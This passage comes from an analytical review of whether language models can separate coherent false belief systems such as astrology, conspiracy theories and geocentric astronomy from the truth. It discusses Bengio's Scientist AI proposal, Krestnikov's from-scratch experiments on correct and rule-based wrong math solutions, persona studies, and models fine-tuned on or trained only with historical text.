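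Believers can blunt this by adding that somebody would fake such evidence. If the forgers are good, the observation has a probability of 0.99 on their version too, and does nothing to separate it from the mainstream view. The price is that "the system is true and somebody is forging the evidence" was less probable from the start than "the system is true". How much protection the addition buys depends on how probable the forgery is, given the rest of the system, and on whether one plot can cover everything:

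| Assumption about faking within the false system | Shift towards the mainstream view after one observation | After three observations |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody fakes anything | 99-fold | 970,000-fold |
| Each observation has its own 5% chance of being a forgery | 17-fold | 4,700-fold |
| There is a 5% chance of one plot that fakes everything | 17-fold | 20-fold |
| Somebody certainly fakes everything | none | none |

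The third row is the most worrying because an all-purpose plot counts against a theory only once, just as a two-part code counts the length of a theory only once, and further evidence of the same kind cannot push the shift beyond 20-fold. In the fourth row, which describes theories of a faked Moon landing quite well, evidence that the plotters could have controlled is useless. The case against such a theory then rests on how improbable the plot was to begin with. Evidence from outsiders still counts, because a plot that has to include a rival country's tracking stations is larger and less probable.

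A reader of text also has the problem that observations arrive as reports. Someone who distrusts astronomers may treat a description of what a telescope showed as just another claim by astronomers. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies a statistical version of this problem, in which only a fraction of the data is genuine and the rest could be anything. If half the data is genuine, the fake half might look the same except for a shift by a fixed amount, and no method can then tell which half is genuine.

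A learner can often produce a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is nearly right. It can then use a few verified data points to pick out the right candidate, and the number it needs grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) adds that the final answer suffers if the candidates are inaccurate. These results concern quantities such as averages, so they apply to belief systems only by analogy. The analogy is encouraging because the untrusted text supplies the candidate systems, and a learner could use a handful of trusted facts to choose among them.

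Trusted facts help only if they settle questions on which the two systems disagree, though. If the systems disagree on one checkable question in ten, 22 facts chosen at random have a 90% chance of including at least one that separates them. If they disagree on one in a thousand, the same chance requires about 2,300 facts. For example, thousands of verified planetary positions would do little to separate Ptolemy's system from Copernicus's, because the two predict similar positions.

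### Recording who said what

Yoshua Bengio, who heads the non-profit laboratory LawZero, has proposed a way of building trusted facts into an AI system's training data, called Scientist AI. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) describes two forms for storing a sentence X. If the developers are sure of X, they record "X is true". Otherwise they record "someone wrote X", which is true even when X is false. Tweets and claims in scientific papers both go into the second form.

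In the formal argument of their July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues use the factual form only for direct measurements, the output of programs that have been run, proven statements, and hypotheses whose truth the system must estimate. Every other record carries its author, place of publication and date, so that the system can learn which sources to trust. The system is a neural network that takes a question and some context and returns a probability. It is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a starting assumption (the *prior*) and all the records.

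Most subjects have few verified records, so the design makes the network assess claims about them indirectly. Whenever it has to explain why someone wrote X, it must include the truth of X among the possible explanations. The truth of X is then a *latent variable*, which the system has to infer because nobody observes it directly. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio gives the example of many people writing that the Earth is flat. Given everything else in the data, a better explanation than a flat Earth is that these people belong to a group with false beliefs. To get the system's own estimate, a user would ask about X in the factual form, since a question in the other form would return what people tend to say.

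### Would it separate a false system from the truth?

In the formal argument, an "honest" answer is one that matches the posterior, which Bengio and colleagues state can be mistaken if the prior is bad or the data are too few. They assume a broad prior that favours short descriptions and a set of candidate models that includes a correct one. They also assume that nobody has curated the data to mislead, and that the data eventually reveal everything observable facts could reveal about which model is right. That last assumption takes for granted much of what is in question, because it guarantees enough useful contact points in the long run but not in any given collection.

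A single false claim can explain many statements, so the paper's assumption that facts win out by doing this also doesn't help much. "The planets shape temperament" would explain millions of horoscopes, and so would "astrologers share a rulebook". The system has to learn the rulebook either way to predict what astrologers write, so a preference for short descriptions probably gives only a modest reason to call the rules false. Conspiracy theorists can likewise reverse Bengio's flat-Earth explanation and say that scientists are the group with the shared false story. Recording who said what stops the system from mistaking repetition for truth, but it doesn't show which group's story is false.

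Verified records can overcome the defense that evidence against a conspiracy theory was faked. The mathematics treats every recorded observation as true, so once a measurement is in the factual form, the theory's defenders can no longer claim that somebody invented the result. A plotter might still have tampered with the instrument, but that is a narrower and less probable explanation. Where the possibility of faking had cut the shift in the odds from 99-fold to almost nothing, verified records should restore most of the shift.

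How well this works would vary from system to system:

- The flat Earth should be easy. The paper's example is a claim from the Flat Earth Society that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards at 9.8 metres per second squared. A dropped ball cannot refute this, because it would hit a rising floor in just the same way. But gravity is about half a per cent stronger at the poles than at the equator, and a flat Earth accelerating uniformly would show no such difference.
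- Astrology would split. Raw data on birth dates and personality scores would count against the claim that the moment of birth shapes temperament. Nothing anyone could measure bears on whether Venus rules Libra, so the probability of that claim should stay near wherever the prior put it.
- For a conspiracy theory, the outcome depends on whether the developers verify the evidence themselves. "The laboratory reported that the rock came from the Moon" leaves the plot intact, while a direct measurement of the rock does not.

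Much therefore depends on whoever sorts the records into facts and claims. Bengio and colleagues say the sorting should be conservative, treating nearly everything as a mere claim, but this leaves few verified facts to test the claims against. If the sorting is too lax, the system treats the errors that get through as certain. Their example of a verified fact is that the Earth orbits the Sun, which astronomers inferred from many measurements rather than observing directly. A careful sorter in 1500 who allowed inferences of that kind would have entered a motionless Earth as a fact, and no later testimony could have corrected it. Accepting only raw measurements as facts would avoid this problem, but the system would have to work out more for itself.

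The factual form also might not keep its meaning on subjects with no verified records. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that developers can reward true answers only about things they can observe, and that this training need not make a system report what it believes. A network might learn that the factual form means "what the developers would accept as verified". This reading agrees with the correct one on most measurements and theorems, so training would do little to favor the correct one.

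Bengio said in the 2025 talk that he couldn't completely rule out a drift in the meaning of latent variables. The formal paper suggests tests, such as asking both whether people assert a claim and whether it is true, rewording the claim, and checking that the model doesn't accept a claim together with its denial. A coherent set of false beliefs could pass the last two tests, since its claims survive rewording and rarely contradict each other. The first test is more informative, because a model that has learned the distinction should give a high probability that astrologers assert something and a low probability that it is true.

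These are still predictions about a design. The paper states requirements for the sorting step but gives no finished algorithm and reports no trained system. Ordinary language models learn from text without this sorting. Researchers have begun fine-tuning models on text marked as false to test whether explicit labels would help.

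## Models trained from scratch on correct and consistently wrong answers

An ideal text predictor would match the frequencies in its training text, but real models may not. This is hard to check in commercial models because outsiders can't count how often each answer occurs in the training text. Krestnikov instead trained models from scratch, mostly on program-generated text, which made it possible to count every answer.

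### Problems with two solutions

The program writes problems in multi-step arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, and works through each one step by step in plain English. The main corpora contain 5,000 different problems. Each problem appears with a correct solution and at least one wrong one, and the text doesn't mark which is correct. Algebra software verifies which solutions are correct.

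In one corpus, each wrong solution has its own random error at a random step. In another, the same false rule produces the wrong answer to every problem of a given type. The false rule for multiplication replaces a × b with a × (b − 1), so 17 × 6 becomes 85 and 28 × 3 becomes 56. A false rule for derivatives drops terms. These are very simple coherent false systems, with no vocabulary of their own and no way to explain away failures.

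The models range from 3.5 million to 3.08 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Even the largest is small by current standards, and it was trained only on generated mathematics. Most of the detailed results come from models with 3.5, 12, 26 and 86 million parameters. Each of these processed about 41 million characters, one at a time, so it had to learn English spelling as well as calculus.

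### From 85% to 59%

Early versions of the paper relied on pair accuracy, which Krestnikov measured on new problems. The results looked like a strong preference for truth that grew with the size of the model and vanished as soon as the errors followed a rule:

| Parameters | Pair accuracy, random errors | Pair accuracy, one false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 65.3% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 74.6% | 44.5% |
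| 26 million | 81.1% | 45.8% |
| 86 million | 85.2% | 51.0% |

The gap between random errors and a false rule remained when Krestnikov made the number of wrong steps equal. A false rule normally makes about three steps of a typical solution wrong, while a random error makes one wrong. With the same number of steps made wrong at random, the smallest model still reached 74.5%, compared with 47.2% for the false rule. In this test, and in several of those below, each problem appeared only once, with either a correct or a wrong solution. The gap also appeared in a 420-million-parameter model with a more modern design, which scored 86.8% with random errors and 50.6% with the false rule.

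The contrast also appeared when the contradictory mathematics made up only 8% of a corpus of educational web pages. An early version of the paper reported pair accuracies of 76.8% and 46.7%, from one run with each kind of error. The revised version uses two runs of a 490-million-parameter model for this test and presents the pair accuracies as descriptive.

But a model that only matched the frequencies in its training data would also score highly against random errors, so these figures don't establish a preference for truth. Pair accuracy also doesn't measure how strongly a model prefers the correct solution. A model that assigned 51% probability to the correct solution and 49% to the wrong one on every problem would score 100%.

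The aggregate share avoids both difficulties because it counts all the wrong answers together. Krestnikov measured it on the training problems, where the counts are known and frequency matching predicts 50%. At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share was 59.0% when the wrong answers were random errors and 48.8% when they followed one false rule.

The contrast remains but is much smaller. Most of the gap between 50% and 85% came from how the wrong answers divide their probability. When the correct answers compete with a single false rule, the model shows no preference for truth on either measure, as the theory predicts.

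The remaining nine points are harder to interpret. They could reflect a preference for the correct method, which is easier to learn than thousands of unrelated slips. But the aggregate share counts only wrong answers that the error process could produce. A model that has learned the errors imprecisely might also put some probability on strings that no error could produce, and the share leaves these out. If they took about three tenths of the 50% that belongs on wrong answers, the share would rise from 50% to 59% even though the correct answer's probability had not changed.

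Correct solutions may also be easier to predict. In an exploratory test, Krestnikov trained models only on wrong solutions, and the models still ranked correct solutions above random wrong ones in 54% to 60% of pairs. This may be because correct derivations tend to have simpler numbers and more regular signs.

A small preference can matter when a model has to print one answer. In an early version, models wrote solutions to 500 problems, always choosing the most probable next character. At 86 million parameters, those trained on random errors got 52.8% right, and those trained on the false rules got 35.6%. After training on random errors, an ideal frequency matcher that always printed its most probable answer would have got every problem right. The models fell well short of that mainly because the mathematics was hard for them, and those trained on random errors solved none of the multi-step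 arithmetic.

### Two experiments that did not hold up

In the early versions, some corpora had several false rules for each type of problem, and the program picked one at random for each wrong solution. Pair accuracy for the smallest model was 46.6% with one false rule, 77.6% with two, and 88.3% with ten. Krestnikov took this as evidence that compression drives the preference for truth, since a learner needs extra bits to record which false rule applies to which problem.

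A simpler explanation, that the model matches how often each answer appears in training, predicts the same jump. When two false rules split the wrong half of the corpus, each gets 25% and the correct answer gets 50%. A model that matches these frequencies therefore gives the correct answer a higher probability in every pair, although the wrong answers together are as probable as before. With ten false rules, each gets 5%, so the margin is wider. Pair accuracy can't distinguish frequency matching from a preference for truth, and the revised paper withdraws the multi-rule experiment as evidence.

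The pattern also wasn't general. Krestnikov repeated the experiment in an invented world of animals, plants, minerals and potions, described in ordinary sentences. Increasing the number of false alternatives from one to two lowered pair accuracy from 46.6% to 39.8%, and sixteen alternatives raised it only to 60.0%.

The revised paper also withdraws the experiments on description length. Krestnikov had expected longer false theories to do worse in them, but they did not. An early version also compared pair accuracy with compressibility, using gzip, a standard compression program. Across nine conditions, pair accuracy tended to be higher where gzip compressed the correct solutions better than the wrong ones, with a rank correlation of 0.68. But four of the nine were multi-rule conditions, and without them the correlation is 0.5 over five conditions, far too few to support a conclusion.

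In one condition with a single false rule, the correct answer came out above 50%, although frequency matching and the compression argument both predict a tie. Krestnikov has no explanation for this. The result might be specific to that rule, but until someone finds the cause, it is a reason not to treat the 50% prediction as a law.

### Several false rules with a pattern

Picking a false rule at random makes the false system partly unpredictable, because a learner can't tell which rule comes next. Real systems are more orderly. An astrologer, for example, has dozens of rules, but the chart determines which apply.

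As a control, Krestnikov built a version of this called the learnable selector. It also has several false rules, but the choice among them follows a pattern that a model could in principle learn. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer's aggregate share of the probability was 43.4%, so the false system held more than half even though it had several rules.

Yet the correct answer still did better than the wrong answer that fits the pattern, at 65.1%. These two figures are compatible if the model has learned all the false rules without fully learning when each applies. It would then spread the probability it gives to wrong answers over several of them, leaving each less likely than the correct one. A model that had mastered the pattern would put nearly all of that probability on one wrong answer, making it more likely than the correct one.

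This makes the control somewhat worrying for larger models. If a larger model learned the pattern better, the selected false answer could score higher than the correct one even though the balance between the two systems hadn't changed. On pair accuracy alone, that would look like a sudden loss of truthfulness. Krestnikov's result is for only one model size, so it doesn't show whether this happens.

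### When one side has more text

Correct and wrong solutions rarely come in equal numbers outside a laboratory. Krestnikov varied the mixture for the 3.5-million-parameter model:

| Correct and wrong solutions in the corpus | Pair accuracy, random errors | Pair accuracy, one false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 80% | 47% |
| 40% and 60% | 79% | 28% |
| 30% and 70% | 75% | 15% |
| 20% and 80% | 69% | 10% |

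With one false rule, the model usually prefers the answer that is more common in its training data. It prefers the false answer in 72% of pairs when 60% of the corpus is false, and in 90% when 80% is. These percentages don't mean that the model exaggerates the majority, because a model that matched the corpus frequencies exactly would prefer the false answer in every pair at either mixture. The small model's estimates vary from problem to problem, and a 60 to 40 majority is small enough that this variation reverses the preference fairly often.

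When errors are random, the model favors the correct answer in most pairs, and still does in 67% of them when 90% of the solutions are wrong. Frequency matching would give roughly the same result, though an early version of the paper attributed it to compressibility overriding frequency.

The majority effect is discouraging for a subject like astrology, because astrologers have written nearly all the text about what Mars in the tenth house means for a career.

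### One swap of names across Wikipedia

Unlike most subjects, mathematics has exact rules, so Krestnikov repeated the comparison with 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. Half of the training text was original, and the other half had its names changed, either at random or by the global swap that replaces France with Japan and Paris with Tokyo. Krestnikov then tested the models on 2,000 pairs of paragraphs that were not in the training text.

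Random replacement gave pair accuracies of 70% to 71% at all four sizes from 3.5 million to 86 million parameters. The global swap gave 48.7% for the smallest model and 45.9% for the largest. Unlike in mathematics, larger models did no better with random errors. Accuracy with these errors was highest on places, at up to 82% for the smallest model, and lowest on plain numbers, at 61%. A place name usually has other names nearby that fit or don't fit it, while a number is often hard to guess from its surroundings.

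The test paragraphs were new to the models, which suggests that pair accuracy here mostly measures whether names go together rather than knowledge of particular facts. Paris fits with other French names, and replacing it at random breaks that fit. Under the global swap, the names still go together, so a model has little basis for telling the swapped paragraph from the original.

The swap also makes it fairly easy for false text to stay consistent. It can even produce true sentences, as when "Paris is the capital of France" becomes "Tokyo is the capital of Japan". Other sentences become badly wrong, but the rest of the paragraph seldom contradicts them, because the list has changed the surrounding names as well. A theory that keeps most of the surrounding facts, such as the claim that the Moon landing was staged, can conflict with the true account in far more places.

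### Making the false rule fail a check

In the mathematical corpora, every problem is a contact point because a correct rule and a false rule both answer it, but nothing else in the text depends on which answer is right. A student who had learned a false rule for derivatives would soon run into contradictions when working with tangents or plugging in numbers. Krestnikov tried to introduce contradictions of this kind.

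In *chained verification*, each solution is followed by a calculation that checks it. For example, the false multiplication rule gives 17 × 6 = 85. Dividing 85 by 6 should recover the 17, but it gives about 14.17, which is 2.83 too low. With a correct solution, the discrepancy is zero. Other chains substitute the solution into its equation, or compare a derivative with the slope between two nearby points.

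The checks raised pair accuracy a good deal, but less in larger models:

| Parameters | One false rule, no checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 47.2% | 70.9% |
| 12 million | 49.6% | 64.2% |
| 86 million | 51.4% | 60.5% |

When Krestnikov kept the chained tasks but removed the final check, pair accuracy was 44.3%, so the checks themselves produce the effect. The arithmetic appears to correct a false rule that training would otherwise have left in place, as optimists about consistency pressure hope.

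Pair accuracy can't establish that, because the check also makes the wrong solution harder to predict. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.5 each to the correct rule and the false rule, and that after the false rule it assigns equal probability to a hundred possible discrepancies. The correct solution, where the discrepancy is always zero, has a probability of 0.5, while each complete wrong solution has a probability of 0.005. The correct solution is therefore more probable in every pair, even though the model is as likely to apply the false rule as before. The same flaw invalidated the multi-rule experiment. Adding up the probabilities of all the possible discrepancies would remove it, as would scoring only the lines before the check.

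The decline with size also has two possible explanations. Krestnikov suggests that larger models learn the false rule more easily than the weaker signal from the checks, in which case scale alone might not fix the problem. But the discrepancy is determined by the problem and the false rule, so a model that is better at arithmetic could predict more of it and assign the wrong solution a higher probability. That would shrink the gap in pair accuracy even if the model's leaning towards either rule stayed the same.

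The differences between types of check fit this second interpretation fairly well. Reversing an arithmetic problem, where the false rule leaves awkward fractions, gave 95.8%, while predicting a value from a tangent line gave 37.5%. A tangent only approximates a curve, so even correct solutions leave a small discrepancy and lose the advantage of ending in zero.

An early version of the paper also covered regular failures. The false multiplication rule always falls short by exactly *a*, so every comparison with the correct answers shows the same kind of shortfall. Adding such comparisons left pair accuracy at about 49%, whether or not the false theory came with an ad hoc correction to explain the failure away.

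Pair accuracy is less misleading here than with the checks because each problem has only one wrong answer. A model trained to predict text can learn a predictable failure just as it learns any other pattern. It should also be able to learn a predictable excuse, such as the conspiracy writer's reply that the plotters forged the evidence.

### Correct tasks from a neighbouring subject

Krestnikov's other test of contact leaves the false solutions alone and adds new tasks that use derivatives correctly, such as finding a tangent line or evaluating a derivative at a point. The false derivative rule now has to coexist with text in which the true rule gives the right results. Only the 3.5-million-parameter model took this test, in four runs:

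| Added correct tasks | Pair accuracy on derivatives | Pair accuracy on other problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 51.1% |
| 10% of the corpus | 39.4% | 47.9% |
| 25% | 56.0% | 48.8% |
| 50% | 45.4% | 47.6% |

Without added tasks, the model clearly favored the false derivative rule, possibly because dropping terms produces simpler text. When added tasks made up a quarter of the corpus, the model favored the correct rule slightly more than half the time. The improvement was smaller when they made up half the corpus, which Krestnikov attributes to dilution, since fewer ordinary derivative problems were left to learn from.

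These tasks bring the false rule into conflict with other text, but they also make the true rule more common. If the original corpus had equal numbers of the four problem types, the true rule accounts for about 79% of the text using either derivative rule when the added tasks make up 25% of the corpus, and 90% when they make up half. The smallest model is very sensitive to such changes. Its pair accuracy shifted by 19 points when the share of correct answers went from 50% to 40%. A rise of 21 points could therefore come entirely from a modest increase in the frequency of the true rule.

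Pair accuracy can't distinguish those two explanations. A fairer test would add equal amounts of text using each derivative rule, where only the true rule gives results that agree with the rest of mathematics. Any shift towards the truth would then have to come from that agreement.

In the earlier test, when 80% of the solutions followed one rule, the model preferred that rule in 90% of pairs. Here, with a similar majority for the true rule, the model preferred it in only 56% of pairs. The model seems to have treated most of the added tasks as a separate kind of text, with little bearing on how to solve an ordinary derivative problem. If so, a model may keep a false rule in the subject where it learned it, even when that subject directly overlaps with another.

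Neither test provides much evidence about the opposite danger, that a false system might damage established knowledge. Pair accuracy on the other types of problem hardly changed, but the corpus contained false rules for those problems too, so the model had no secure knowledge of them to lose. Krestnikov's models learned true and false answers together from the start. A better test for damage would use large pretrained models that know a fact before they encounter the falsehood.

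### Speakers who are reliable across subjects

Krestnikov's main corpora contain no information about who wrote each solution, so his models couldn't separate the two systems by speaker. Three years earlier, Joshi and colleagues had trained small models on text with named speakers to study how a model could learn to distinguish truth from falsehood without anyone labelling either. They argued that the model learns a *persona*, a type of speaker that it infers from text and uses to predict what comes next. If people who are right about vaccines also tend to be right about the climate, and write in similar ways, a model can learn "reliable source" as a type.

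Joshi and colleagues used the invented arithmetic operators already described in their experiment. The main test had seven speakers and four operators. Two speakers were mostly truthful on all four operators, and one was mostly untruthful on all four. The other four speakers appeared in training with only three of the operators, and ranged from mostly untruthful to mostly truthful on all three. The researchers then asked the model to continue equations in which these four speakers used the missing operator.

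The model favoured the true meaning for the speaker who had always been truthful and the false meaning for the one who had always been untruthful. Its predictions for the two mixed speakers varied much more between the ten runs. The model had never seen any of the four use this operator, so it must have carried over what it had learned about their reliability elsewhere. Separating speakers in this way would let a model predict a conspiracy writer's view of an event that the writer has never mentioned.

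A second experiment used four speakers and between 8 and 20 operators. Joshi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations for half of the operators to predict whether its next answer would be true, then tested the classifier on the other half. The classifier did better when two speakers were truthful about everything than when each speaker was truthful about a different set of operators. Without a common type of reliable speaker, the classifier could learn little that applied to new operators.

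Joshi and colleagues decided at random which meaning of an operator to call true, and made both about equally hard to compute. The experiment therefore shows that a model can separate two groups and extend each group's answers to new questions, but it gives no reason for the model to favor the truthful group's answers when the prompt names nobody.

Real speakers are also less consistent, and the model generalised incorrectly in the variant where reliability differed between operators. An arithmetic experiment can't show how much real text resembles the consistent version.

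Joshi and colleagues looked for the same thing in a real language model, Alpaca, an early instruction-following system. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions, such as whether blood type affects personality, that people often answer with common misconceptions. Fine-tuning on correct answers to most of the questions raised Alpaca's truthfulness on the remaining ones from 31.7% to 58.0% by human judgement. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 6.7%. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia did not help, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the gain.

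The questions had no facts in common, which suggests that fine-tuning changed the kind of speaker the model was imitating rather than teaching it the answers. Fine-tuning on true answers may also have taught the model to say "no" more often, because that is often the right reply to a TruthfulQA question. On a separate set of misconceptions, fine-tuning on true answers raised truthfulness only from 54.2% to 59.4%, well within the margin of error. Fine-tuning on false answers cut it to 30.7%, so the untruthful persona clearly carried over.

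A classifier could also predict from Alpaca's activations, before the model began its answer, whether that answer would be truthful. The predictions were only moderately good, scoring about 65% on a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The model had seen only the question at that point, so Joshi and colleagues think it was responding to the question's style or to false assumptions in it. For example, a question about how the government covered something up sounds as if it was written by someone who believes in the cover-up, and a model that continues in the same voice may answer as that person would.

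## Models trained on pre-Copernican astronomy and other historical text

Joshi and colleagues suspected that the style of a question influenced whether Alpaca answered truthfully. Old astronomy books are useful for studying this because they combine a false theory with an easily recognisable style. De Bernardis (2026), in *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, trained models on such books and recorded how the models explained the sky separately from what they claimed about it.

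The change from Ptolemy to Copernicus suits this kind of experiment because it mostly rearranged familiar things. A *heliocentric* (Sun-centred) system uses the same Sun, planets and circles as a *geocentric* (Earth-centred) one, so a model trained only on geocentric books already has the vocabulary to describe the alternative. Medicine, by contrast, needed a new kind of object, the germ, to replace the four humours.

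### A small model trained on Ptolemy

In the first experiment, De Bernardis trained a 110-million-parameter model, Model A, from scratch on 2,851 documents from Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly old books. De Bernardis left out works on astronomy and science, then deleted passages that mentioned Copernicus, Galileo, the Earth's orbit and related ideas. Model B was made by training Model A further. Four fifths of the new text came from works written before Copernicus, including translations of Ptolemy's *Almagest*, Aristotle's *De Caelo* and Sacrobosco's medieval textbook on the sphere.

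Both models then continued 112 openings, 15 times each. The openings imitated medieval scholars, as in "Concerning the seeming retrogression of the planets, it must be said that". Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled every continuation:

| Label | Model A (general text) | Model B (after the old astronomy) |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions a moving Earth | 8.3% | 5.7% |
| Clearly asserts that the Earth moves | 4.2% | 3.3% |
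| Geocentric | 3.3% | 1.9% |
| About astronomy, with no clear position | 41.0% | 54.8% |

After training on geocentric books, the model made fewer geocentric statements, about 32 in 1,680 continuations instead of 55. Hedging phrases such as "it seems" or "according to" appeared in 20.2% of continuations, up from 11.6%. De Bernardis concludes that the training changed the model's style more than the doctrine it expressed.

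The drop also has more mundane explanations. An astronomical handbook is mostly about angles and circles and seldom repeats that the Earth stands still, so a good imitation of one will often be labeled "no clear position". The geocentric label also excluded any text that mentioned a moving Earth, and Ptolemy discusses a rotating Earth in order to reject it. If the filters left that chapter in, a faithful imitation of it could have been excluded too. Finally, about 94% of the output was only partly coherent, so any label for it is rather uncertain.

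The models sometimes generated statements that the Earth moves, although De Bernardis had tried to remove that idea from their training text. If the filtering worked, the models must have put the idea together from other material. It seems at least as likely that the idea leaked through, because the general text included fairly recent literature and history, and keyword filters can miss a passing remark about the turning Earth. The prompts may also have suggested the idea, since more than 80% of the mentions came from those phrased as questions. In one continuation, Model B described the whole Earth as turning on its axis, but only after explaining the seasons by Saturn's retreat to the north in Leo. De Bernardis doesn't present these outputs as a rediscovery of Copernicus.

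### Frame and stance in a larger model

The second experiment started from Qwen2.5-7B, whose training text almost certainly covered both modern and medieval astronomy. De Bernardis fine-tuned it on the same old astronomy books with QLoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. One version was trained for 500 steps and another for 1,000. Each model produced 560 continuations, five for each of the same 112 openings.

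This time the judge labelled two things separately. The *explanatory frame* is the system a text uses to explain the sky. It is premodern if the text relies on celestial spheres or epicycles, and modern if it relies on planets orbiting the Sun. The *stance* is the position the text takes, which can be geocentric, heliocentric or ambiguous. The judge labelled one answer, for example, both premodern and heliocentric. When asked why the Sun passes through the zodiac each year, the model trained for 1,000 steps attributed it to the Earth's motion, in the prose of an old treatise.

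Almost no geocentric statements appeared outside the premodern frame, so their overall rate is close to a product of two numbers:

P(geocentric) ≈ P(geocentric | premodern frame) × P(premodern frame)

| Model | Premodern frame | Geocentric within that frame | Product | Measured geocentric rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 30.9% | 24.3% | 7.5% | 8.2% |
| 500 steps | 64.5% | 22.7% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
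| 1,000 steps | 65.4% | 23.5% | 15.4% | 15.9% |

The model put the Earth at the centre roughly twice as often because the frame became about twice as common. Within the frame, it was no more likely to do so than before.

This would be expected if the model uses writing style to distinguish medieval from modern astronomy. If it has already learned both, fine-tuning can improve its predictions of the new books just by raising the probability it assigns to a medieval writer, without changing the claims it predicts that writer will make. In the terms used earlier, the writer's identity is the latent variable. The speed of the change is also consistent with this explanation, since most of it had happened by step 500.

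### Did the content change as well?

De Bernardis reports that the original model used the premodern frame 35.2% of the time in one table and 30.9% in another. The results for the four kinds of prompt average 30.9%, so the 35.2% figure is probably mistaken or defined differently. The discrepancy makes little difference, because the frame's share grows 1.9-fold if it started at 35.2% and 2.1-fold if it started at 30.9%.

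The rate also stayed stable under stricter labels, which required explicit machinery for the premodern frame and a clearer commitment for the geocentric stance. Under these labels, the frame's share rose from about 23% to 56%, while the geocentric rate within it went from 32% to 33%. The results for each kind of prompt are similar. Assuming all the geocentric statements fell within the frame, the rate within it went from 35% to 31% for astronomy prompts, from 34% to 27% for declarative ones and from 15% to 16% for questions.

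These samples are small, however. The original model produced only about 173 continuations in the premodern frame, so a real change of several percentage points in either direction could have gone undetected.

The drop in heliocentric statements is harder to explain by a change of frame alone. They fell from 12.7% to 2.2% of premodern continuations. Had the rate stayed at 12.7%, the larger share of premodern continuations after fine-tuning would have put heliocentric statements in about 8% of all continuations, but they appeared in only 1.4%. Among premodern continuations that took either side, the geocentric share rose from 66% to 91%. Fine-tuning therefore also changed what the model wrote within the premodern frame, mainly by replacing heliocentric claims with ambiguous ones.

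The premodern frame may be too broad a category. It could include both a Victorian lecturer who describes the old spheres but knows that the Earth moves, and Sacrobosco, who doesn't know this. Fine-tuning might then have shifted the model from the lecturer to Sacrobosco without changing what either would say. The model would still separate beliefs by speaker, but with more than two speakers. However, the labels can't distinguish this from the model becoming less likely to say that the Earth moves whenever it writes in an old style.

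There is less evidence about whether the model retained modern astronomy after fine-tuning. Within the modern frame, heliocentric statements stayed at about two thirds (68.7% before fine-tuning and 66.7% after 1,000 steps). But if every heliocentric statement used one of the two frames, the published rates imply that the modern frame shrank from about a quarter of the continuations to about 2%, or roughly ten texts.

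All the prompts were also in scholastic style. The original model already answered 13% of the astronomy prompts and 15% of the declarative ones with geocentric text, before training on any of De Bernardis's books. A prompt that sounds like Sacrobosco makes an answer in the same style more likely. The experiment included no plain modern question about whether the Earth moves, where damage to established knowledge would matter most.

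Another weakness is that a single model assigned every label, including the stricter ones. It labelled a text heliocentric if the text supported either a moving Earth or a Sun-centred order, so a text that described the Earth as spinning at the centre of the universe would count as heliocentric.

### Models that have read only old text

After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 still had modern astronomy in its weights. Asking a modern model to play Charles Darwin, as in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), doesn't remove later science either. Several developers have instead trained models from scratch on text published before a chosen year. In physics books from 1880, the mainstream view is that light waves travel through a medium called the ether. A model that only matches how often claims appear in those books should state this view as fact, with no rival system to distinguish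 it from.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, and *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes the larger Talkie-1930. Kocur built smaller models in Polish for *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026). GPT-1900 is an open project with several versions, including some for physics.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Later knowledge found |
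|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens of English, 1700–1913 | The founding of Czechoslovakia (1918) and of the International Labour Organization (1919) |
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens of English, up to 1930 | Roosevelt's presidency, parts of the Second World War, the division of Germany |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 22 billion tokens of English, nominally before 1900 | Some text from after 1900 in the standard version |
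| Wieszcz-XIX (largest) | 349 million | 6.7 billion tokens of Polish, 1800–1918 | Between 0.04% and 0.38% of the text is later work from one of its two sources |

Text from after the cutoff mostly leaks into the training data because it is misdated. A library may date every volume of a journal by the year the journal began, so a volume from 1919 can be labeled 1882. Luo and colleagues traced what TypewriterLM had learned about Czechoslovakia to a volume of an American series on mineral resources that started in 1882. An earlier version had also learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789. Levine and colleagues add that old books can contain modern introductions and footnotes.

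A modern theory that leaks into historical training data would be harder to notice than a modern event. Kocur searched for later dates and for words such as "Gestapo", but points out that this cannot catch a modern book that avoids modern vocabulary. For example, an editor's footnote saying that the ether does not exist might contain no date and only words that a physicist in 1880 would have known.

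Teaching a model to hold a conversation can introduce modern ideas too. Levine and colleagues used Claude to rate Talkie's answers and then to chat with it for further training. They acknowledge that such feedback makes Talkie's behaviour less true to its period. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues accepted only answers whose words came from an old source passage or a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". That should limit the problem, though a modern model still helped choose the examples and write the questions.

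The cutoff year also determines which theories a model can be used to study. Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and general relativity in 1915, so text up to 1930 covers both the ether and its replacement. If Talkie-1930's answers cast doubt on the ether, the reason may simply be that its training text includes work by physicists who rejected the theory. GPT-1900 would be a better choice for studying the ether, if its training text contains nothing from after its cutoff.

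### Tests on events, vocabulary and style

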